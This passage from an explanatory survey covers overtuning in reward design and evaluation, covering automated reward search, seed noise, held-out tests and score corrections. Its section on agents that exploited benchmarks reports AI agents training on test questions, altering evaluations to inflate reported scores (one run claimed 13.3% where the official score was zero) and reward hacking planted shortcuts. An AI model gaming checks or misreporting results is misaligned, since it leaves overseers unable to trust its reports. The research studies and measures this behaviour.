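| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The language model was well ahead in the last round, but the expert's best round beat the model's best by 13 points. A team would normally keep its best setting, so comparing the best rounds is closer to practice. The expert's lead is more than four standard errors for 250 test laps. Lap times at those two settings were almost the same, at 850 steps for the expert and 855 for the model.

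The model made small changes, while the expert made large ones that helped reach a better setting but also led to the collapse in round 5, when 52% of attempts ran out of time. The model was ahead early, and a team limited to two training runs would have done much better with it. However, each figure comes from one trained policy and might change with a different seed. The study also had only one expert and one sequence of proposals from the model.

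### Gran Turismo without a numerical target

Eureka needs a metric that can score every policy automatically. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted agents to win races in a video game while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, a goal that is hard to put into a number. In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents with five of them. GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and picked a winner. One of the researchers then described that agent's faults in words for the next round. After four rounds, the researchers trained an agent with the winning reward for five times as long.

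The final test relied on measurements that the search had not used. Each agent started last against 19 opponents. It failed if it spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five agents trained with the reward that experts had refined over years for GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent.

| Version, ten searches each | Passed the limits | Placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
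| Five trained rewards per round, human feedback | 10 | 3 |
| One trained reward per round, human feedback | 8 | 1 |
| Five trained rewards per round, no human feedback | 3 | 1 |

A few sentences of human feedback each round apparently mattered more than training five times as many candidates. When a language model wrote the feedback instead, most searches ended with agents that collided or left the track too much. GPT-4.1's choices weren't obviously bad, since it agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time and they agreed with one another 79% of the time. Even with a judge model that agrees with people this often, the search can drift away from what they want.

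Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the poor rewards had the wrong components or just the wrong weights. They refitted the weights of every generated reward to match one that had beaten GT Sophy. On a varied set of recorded drives, the average correlation with that reward rose to nearly 1.0, so nearly all the rewards, including those that had trained poor agents, contained roughly the right components. The language model had chosen the weights while writing the code, with no separate tuning. The researchers suggest that better weights could make the good results more consistent.

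This is the most direct evidence here that weights can matter more than components, but the refitting needed a good reward to copy, which a team doesn't have at the start. A high correlation on recorded drives also doesn't guarantee that training will go well, because a new policy can reach situations missing from the recordings. Refitting the same rewards to match GT Sophy's gave a lower correlation, so the model was mostly recombining one set of ideas that differed from the experts'.

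### An agent that plans its own search

In *Beyond Scripted Search* (September 2026), Li, Tan and Wang let the model decide how to search. Eureka always builds on the best candidate from the previous round. Their system, ARBO, instead gives a language-model agent access to the full record of earlier attempts, including failed ones, with their scores, error messages and training curves for each component. The agent keeps notes on what may have gone wrong and decides what to try next. A separate program trains and scores the candidates, and the agent can't change the recorded results.

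The agent had 128 trained candidates per task, or 72 for walking robots. On the robot-hand tasks, training one candidate took about an hour on average, so a full search needed roughly 128 hours of training. Each type of task had its own acceptance metric, the score that decides whether a new reward replaces the current best:

| Type of task | Acceptance metric |
|---|---|
| Two robot hands handling objects | Success rate |
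| Running a power grid | Operating cost, including blackouts, over 16 scenarios |
| Walking robots | Error in following commands, plus a charge for falls |
| Traffic lights | Average delay in the best training episode |

The best rewards averaged a 91.8% success rate on ten robot-hand tasks, compared with 79.2% for Eureka's method with the same model and budget. All the methods ended with similar results on traffic-light control, where feedback arrives at every step.

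ARBO returns the highest-scoring candidate, and the published success rates are the same scores used to select it, so the main results had no separate test. Li and colleagues call the 16 power-grid scenarios held out, but they also used the average score on those scenarios to pick the winner. Every candidate was trained with the same single seed, so some of the winning score is probably luck, as in any choice of the best of many runs. Li and colleagues retrained the winning rewards with five other seeds, but only to plot learning curves. The rival methods chose from equally many candidates, so ARBO's lead over them is more trustworthy than the 91.8% itself.

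### More attempts, an explicit target and a complete record

Booth and colleagues' participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average in their hour, while Eureka generated 400 per task. Inflation grows slowly with the number of runs, so trying a hundred times as many reward functions doesn't mean a hundred times as much overfitting. Automation also doesn't allow that many more tries when training is slow. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 attempts by agents to improve a language model within ten hours. On average, the agents ran 13.8 evaluations per attempt and trained 3.8 times, about as many times as Booth's participants changed their reward.

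Agents may also search only a narrow range of options. In the same records, only 2.1% of consecutive training runs differed in training method, type of data source or sequence of stages. The rest changed details such as the learning rate or the data format. When a second agent reviewed the results in three further runs, the main agent adopted all 22 of its suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. A large number of attempts can therefore make an agent's search look more thorough than it was.

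Noisy evaluation can harm a long search more than the number of attempts does. Earlier research agents stopped improving or got worse during long searches, and many people blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on Kaggle competitions in *AIRA2*. They fixed the data splits, hid the labels from the agents and used separate data for the search and the final choice. Performance kept rising, from the 81.5th percentile of competitors after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. They concluded that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the data, had caused the earlier declines. Seed noise could have the same effect in reward search.

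Automated tuning also requires someone to state the target explicitly. A person tuning a walking robot may reject a high-scoring policy because the gait looks wrong, even without a written rule about gaits. ARBO's agent reads only text, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect when a policy scores well by moving unnaturally. An explicit metric is easier to inspect and criticize than a person's impression, but the search won't account for anything the metric omits.

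The largest benefit for research may be that agents can keep detailed records. In *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent logs the reason for each training run, its starting checkpoint, data, settings and results, and what to do next. People seldom keep such a complete account of why they changed a weight. Researchers can also replay an agent's run from a saved point with one thing changed. Lim and colleagues restarted a run that had stalled on school mathematics from a saved checkpoint, with a single new instruction to switch from imitating examples to reinforcement learning. The restarted run reached 65.2%, compared with 47.8% for the original. The researchers chose the restarting point and the instruction after seeing how the original run ended, so this is a case study, but others could use the same approach to run the missing experiment on tuning, with agents in place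 of people.

### Agents that exploited the benchmark

The clearest evidence of agents gaming an evaluation they are tuning against comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, one GPU and ten hours. Most of the agents' work was supervised fine-tuning, so the results apply more to the tuning loop in general than to reward weights.

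The rules prohibited training on test questions, but the agents could measure their progress on the target benchmark. In one recorded run, an agent scored its models on 150 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. So even without cheating, the final score partly reflects an evaluation the agents watched as they worked.

In an audit of newly tested agents, a judge model flagged 23 cases of rule-breaking across five agents, mostly for training on benchmark questions or on data closely modelled on those questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest score, received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, but their results support it only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so the cases that the judge caught didn't raise the published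 averages.

Newer models have not solved the problem. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 for their main experiments because its successors, including Claude Fable 5, either varied widely between runs or contaminated the training data. In some of the six runs they analysed, Fable 5 also changed the evaluation, which raised the reported score without improving the model being trained. One run reported 13.3% on a mathematics competition where the official evaluation gave zero.

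Many gains came from changes that were legitimate but still fitted the model to the benchmark. Yu and colleagues found that the changes most often associated with improvement included choosing data similar to the benchmark and matching its prompts and templates. On HealthBench, their agent read its evaluation results and wrote extra training examples in the benchmark's style to address the remaining weaknesses. A human team does much the same when it adds a rubric criterion after reading failures.

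A hidden test can show how much of a score gain is real. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on small prediction tasks, unrelated to language-model training, with a shortcut that raised the public score but didn't work on hidden data. Judge models classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. On the tasks scored by accuracy, these runs typically scored 25 points lower on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with half a point for the other runs. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, the 57.1% doesn't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

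Telling the agents not to rely on such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. A different instruction worked better in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), where agents wrote programs to process recordings of Quran recitation. The agents stopped memorizing answers once the instructions disclosed that a held-out set existed. Perhaps this changed which score they were trying to raise, whereas the rule in *BAITBENCH* left the public score as the goal. But the recitation study had only twelve runs, and its tasks differed from those in *BAITBENCH*. Its best program, written in an hour without supervision, made about a tenth as many errors on held-out data as a system that people had improved over months.

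Developers are now training models to do this work. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected post-training sessions from leading models, kept those that improved the target score, removed any in which they detected cheating, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the rest. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0. The best agent they tested scored 36.4, and the official versions of the small models that agents post-train in the benchmark score 51.1. A session with undetected cheating could pass both filters, and the fine-tuned model would then learn to imitate it.

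## How can a team measure and limit the pressure?

No single check catches every problem that arises when people or agents tune a reward. More seeds and fresh test items expose overtuning, and an evaluation built in a different way can expose a proxy gap. Only retraining with another algorithm shows whether the reward works with just one algorithm. These measures take anywhere from an hour with a spreadsheet to many training runs.

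### Logs, seeds and fresh splits

The easiest precaution is to log every training run and every look at the evaluation used for tuning, including the checkpoints people compared and the failures they read. A log doesn't prevent overtuning, but it records the number of attempts, which a team needs to work out how much of a winning score is luck. No experiment appears to have tested whether teams that keep a log choose better rewards. A log would at least help readers, since published descriptions can be incomplete. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a drive.

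Training each setting with several seeds reduces the noise but multiplies the training compute. In the earlier example of two settings one point apart, a team that ran each setting once and tested it on 500 problems picked the worse one about 37% of the time. Five runs each would lower that to 23%, and ten to 15%.

A search can also draw new validation data for each setting, so that no setting keeps its lead just because it suits one particular sample. Schneider and colleagues tested this on logged hyperparameter searches and found that fresh splits raised the odds of overtuning by about 4% overall. But in searches that used a single validation set and scored models by how well they ranked positive examples above negative ones, fresh splits lowered the odds by 23% and led to better final settings. Reward tuning usually relies on a single validation set too, though with other metrics, so the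 benefit is plausible but unproven.

A team that draws fresh test items should use the same ones for both settings it is comparing. If two models' scores on shared items have a correlation of 0.5, testing them on different items doubles the variance that test noise adds to the difference between their scores.

### Correcting a score for the search behind it

Zhang and colleagues leave the search alone and change the number that people report afterwards. They built their method, SIREN, for searches over prompts, but the same steps would work for a shortlist of models trained with different reward weights:

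1. After the search, the team freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of test items that the search did not use.
2. It splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. On the scoring half, it computes each candidate's score $s_k$ and turns the scores into weights, $q_k = e^{s_k/\tau} / \sum_l e^{s_l/\tau}$. A smaller $\tau$ favours the best candidate more strongly.
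4. On the held-out half, it scores every candidate again and averages these new scores using the weights.
5. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.
6. For the margin of error, it randomly reweights the test items 2,000 times and estimates how far the result moves. This counts an item's effect on the held-out scores and also its effect on the weights.

Choosing a candidate on one half of the items and scoring it on the other half removes the winner's curse, because luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second. In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, the highest score was on average 4.29 points above the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around that score contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, compared with about 94% to 95% for SIREN's intervals.

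The results on real prompts are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared 176 combinations of subject, search method, model and search budget, using mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The highest score differed from their reference value by 1.85 points on average, and SIREN's estimate differed by 0.24. But the reference was SIREN's own weighted mixture, computed from many more splits. In these experiments $\tau$ was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1, so candidates that scored 30% and 40% would get weights of 0.475 and 0.525. The mixture is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, and a prompt's real advantage over that average would count as error.

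When the researchers judged each method against its own target, the errors were 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. In 165 of the 176 cases, both methods were right about whether tuning had beaten the default. This second comparison treats scores on the existing items as the truth, so it can't show how much luck on those items helped the winner.

They also repeated one search ten times. On separate items, the prompts the search returned averaged 35.2%, and the mixtures averaged 34.4%. A team that deploys its best model would therefore report a slightly low figure with SIREN. A smaller $\tau$ would bring the mixture closer to the winner, but the theory needs a smooth rule. In a simulation of near-ties, intervals based on simply picking the winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time.

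SIREN needs answers from every shortlisted model to every item in the pool, but no extra training. It treats the trained models as fixed, so its margin of error doesn't include seed noise. If the team has already chosen one model, testing it once on untouched items is simpler and also gives an unbiased score.

### Evaluations kept out of every decision

To find a proxy gap, a team needs a differently built test of the same skill that it doesn't use to make tuning decisions. *Tulu 3* (2024), on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an early and well-documented example. The developers made their decisions with a development suite of 12 benchmarks and used an unseen suite of seven only on finished models. They designed the unseen tests separately and refined the prompts and answer-checking with older models, so that the new models couldn't influence either.

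For each skill, the developers paired one development test with one unseen test. The table shows how many points the models gained from the end of supervised fine-tuning, the first training stage, to the finished version. These gains are more informative than the scores themselves because the unseen tests are mostly harder.

| Skill | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
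|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Coding | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Following instructions | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the gains carried over to the unseen tests, except in mathematics. (The unseen coding test has only 148 problems, so a change of 4.1 points is six problems.) The larger model gained 9.3 points on MATH, the development test, but almost nothing on DeepMind Mathematics, the unseen one. The developers think this is mainly a matter of format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models had learned to use it everywhere. This often interfered with their reasoning on the unseen test and also made the answer-checking script fail. Part of the gap therefore came from the unseen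 test's grader, which is a reason to read some failures before concluding that a model has lost ability.

The clearest overfitting was in a choice of training data. IFEval, the development test for following instructions, uses 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check. The developers wrote an unseen version with 52 other constraints, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. Including what they call persona data raised the IFEval score from 53.6 to 72.8 but barely changed the score on the unseen version, which was 17.6 with the data and 18.0 without it. A team that looked only at IFEval would probably have kept the data and expected a large improvement in following instructions generally.

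These decisions concerned data and training stages, not reward weights, but a reward component copied from IFEval's 25 constraints could easily have the same effect. Most of the work in this method is building the second suite. For one new test, the developers collected four human judgements on each pair of responses in a sample, just to find an automatic grader that agreed with people.

For a rubric reward, the equivalent is a judge that is not given the training rubric. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a three-judge panel reversed its verdict on the medical model when it judged without the rubric. These judgements cost little, but no study cited here tests whether teams that use them end up with better rewards.

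### Checking the reward before training

A team can find some faults by examining the reward itself. Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks that involve little or no training. Failing any of the first four shows a real problem: unsafe shaping, a ranking of outcomes that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, or a loophole that trained policies exploit. The other four look for warning signs: missing components, components that count the same thing twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

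Suppose a driving reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 3 for a collision, and the trip is 10 km long. A car that stays parked scores 0. A car that crashes halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, so the reward ranks a certain crash above not driving. Raising the penalty to 105 corrects the order, because the crash then scores 5 − 105 = −100.

The check on risk goes further. A completed trip earns 10 points, so a car that completes a share $p$ of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest does exactly as well as a parked car when

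$$10p - 100(1-p) = 0$$

which gives $p = 10/11$. That is ten completed trips for every crash, or one collision per 105 km once the last 5 km are included. In this simple reward, the penalty in points equals the number of kilometres per collision at which driving becomes worthwhile. Someone who wants a million kilometres between collisions needs a penalty of a million points.

Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine published rewards, and seven of them ranked the crash above staying parked. None required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, and the strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.)

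A huge penalty might teach an inexperienced car never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small one and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The lower early penalty is temporary shaping, and the final reward still reflects the real goal.

The hypothetical mathematics team could have done a similar calculation before round 1 and seen, without training a model, that a brevity weight of 0.5 would reward guessing. The driving review shows that such checks find faults, but it doesn't show that correcting them produces better policies.

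### Scoring a reward against an expert's preferences

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends the comparison of two outcomes to many pairs. An expert looks at pairs of recorded attempts and says which is better, and a program totals the reward for each attempt. The coefficient that Muslimani and colleagues use is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

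$P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the expert. If there are 15 pairs, none of them tied, and the reward agrees with the expert on 12, the coefficient is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

In their Lunar Lander study, the researchers showed all 11 practitioners the total reward that their current weights gave to each clip, and showed six of them the coefficient as well. The researchers then trained agents with each person's final reward, using five random seeds. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% when the designer hadn't (p = 0.042). People who saw the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload.

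That is a large effect from a very small sample. The control group had five people, and its average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20. This is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. One more success in that group could easily have made the difference statistically insignificant. The expert was also one of the researchers, though participants were explicitly trying to match that person's preferences.

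Computing the coefficient takes no training runs, so using it can't fit the reward to one algorithm. But a team can still overfit to the pairs. Eight adjustable weights give a lot of freedom to match 15 preferences, and those 15 pairs become a very small evaluation that the team watches while tuning. The expert had labelled 148 pairs in total, so a team in the same position could keep the other 133 for a final check. Even a reward that ranks every recorded attempt correctly can be hard to learn from.

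Only training with a second algorithm or different settings can reveal that problem, and this requires full training runs. Training length also matters. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train longer with the final reward than they did while tuning it, which gives the policy more time to find a loophole that did not appear in the shorter runs.

### Reporting results under other weights

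Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, show one way to check whether a conclusion based on hand-chosen weights holds under different ones. They tested language-model agents that build prediction models from tables of data, and scored the agents' work with weights of 0.55 for performance, 0.15 for planning and 0.30 for code quality, less any penalties. They fixed these weights before comparing the agents' workflows, and measured the quality of the results separately on a hidden test.

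They then reran part of the experiment under a grid of 15 weight profiles, with 120 attempts per profile. Hidden-test quality was 0.521 with the default weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 with the alternatives. No alternative differed significantly from the default. At least one scored higher, which is evidence that nobody had picked the default for its score. The margins of error were fairly wide, however. Swapping the weights for performance and code quality changed the result by 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.049.

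Rescoring old results takes much less compute. Tsymbalov and colleagues applied other weights to 3,360 recorded attempts without running any agent again. The correlation between reward and hidden-test quality within each task was 0.176 with the default weights and ranged from 0.050 to 0.239 across the weight profiles, so reward was a weak guide to quality under all of them. Rescoring also supported their warning about gaming. Agents told to maximize the reward raised it slightly but lost 0.04 to 0.05 in hidden-test quality, and they still scored higher on reward when the performance and code weights were swapped.

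A team training by reinforcement learning can do the same rescoring if it logs each reward component separately. Rescoring shows whether the team's ranking of finished models depends on the weights, but not how the models would have turned out if trained with other weights. The reruns in *GRACE-DS* don't show this either, because the agents received feedback during their work but did not train on the reward.

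### A plan for 30 runs and 2,000 items

Suppose a team can afford 30 training runs and has 2,000 test items. As before, accuracy is around 60%, seed noise is 1.5 points and scores on shared items have a correlation of 0.5. One reasonable plan is the following:

| Stage | Training runs | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 10 settings, one seed each (10 runs) | 500 |
| Second round | The best 3 settings, three new seeds each (9 runs) | Another 500 |
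| Other algorithm | Winner, runner-up and starting weights, once each (3 runs) | The second 500 again |
| Final test | Winner and starting weights, four new seeds each (8 runs) | 1,000 untouched items |

The team can read individual failures in the first round because the second round uses different items. If all ten settings were equally good, the top score in the first round would be about 3.3 points too high. In the second round, the team ignores the old scores and averages three new runs per setting, so the winner's average would be only about 1.1 points too high. The three runs with another algorithm are enough to reveal a collapse, but a difference of less than about six points could be noise.

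Reserving half of the items for the end loses little precision here, because seeds contribute so much of the noise. For two single runs, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points on 1,000 items and 2.4 on all 2,000. However, Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which setting aside data for the final choice made the results worse, because it left less for the search.

In the final test, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the team can establish a gain only if it exceeds about 2.6 points. Unlimited test items would lower that threshold only to about 2.1. A team that needs to detect smaller gains should try fewer settings and train each with more seeds. The team should also decide before scoring which of the four final models it will release, because choosing the one with the best score would be another round of selection.

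This plan measures overtuning but not the proxy gap, because one grader scores all 2,000 items. The team should therefore run the checks on preferences and risk before the first round. At the end, it could ask people to compare 100 pairs of answers from the winner and the starting model. A 60% preference for the winner would be two standard errors above an even split.

### How a held-out evaluation wears out

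If the winner fails the final test, the team will want to change a weight, retrain and test again on the same 1,000 items. Those items would then help select the reward, making them part of the watched evaluation. A setting no better than the starting weights has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the team tests five such settings, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%, assuming independent errors.

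A held-out test can also lose its value when a developer makes a sensible correction. A developer who reads about the LaTeX problem in *Tulu 3* will probably train the next model to use plain text where a question calls for it. The model will score higher on DeepMind Mathematics, and users may well benefit. But because that test prompted the change, the higher score is no longer evidence that the training generalizes to tests nobody considered.

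Teams can slow overfitting to a reused test set by reporting only clear improvements, as the Ladder does, or look for it by checking whether a short prompt can reproduce the result. They can also split the final test items in advance. Using two sealed sets of 500 items instead of one of 1,000 raises the smallest gain the final test can establish only from about 2.6 points to 3.0, and leaves the team an untouched set if it changes the reward after seeing the first result.
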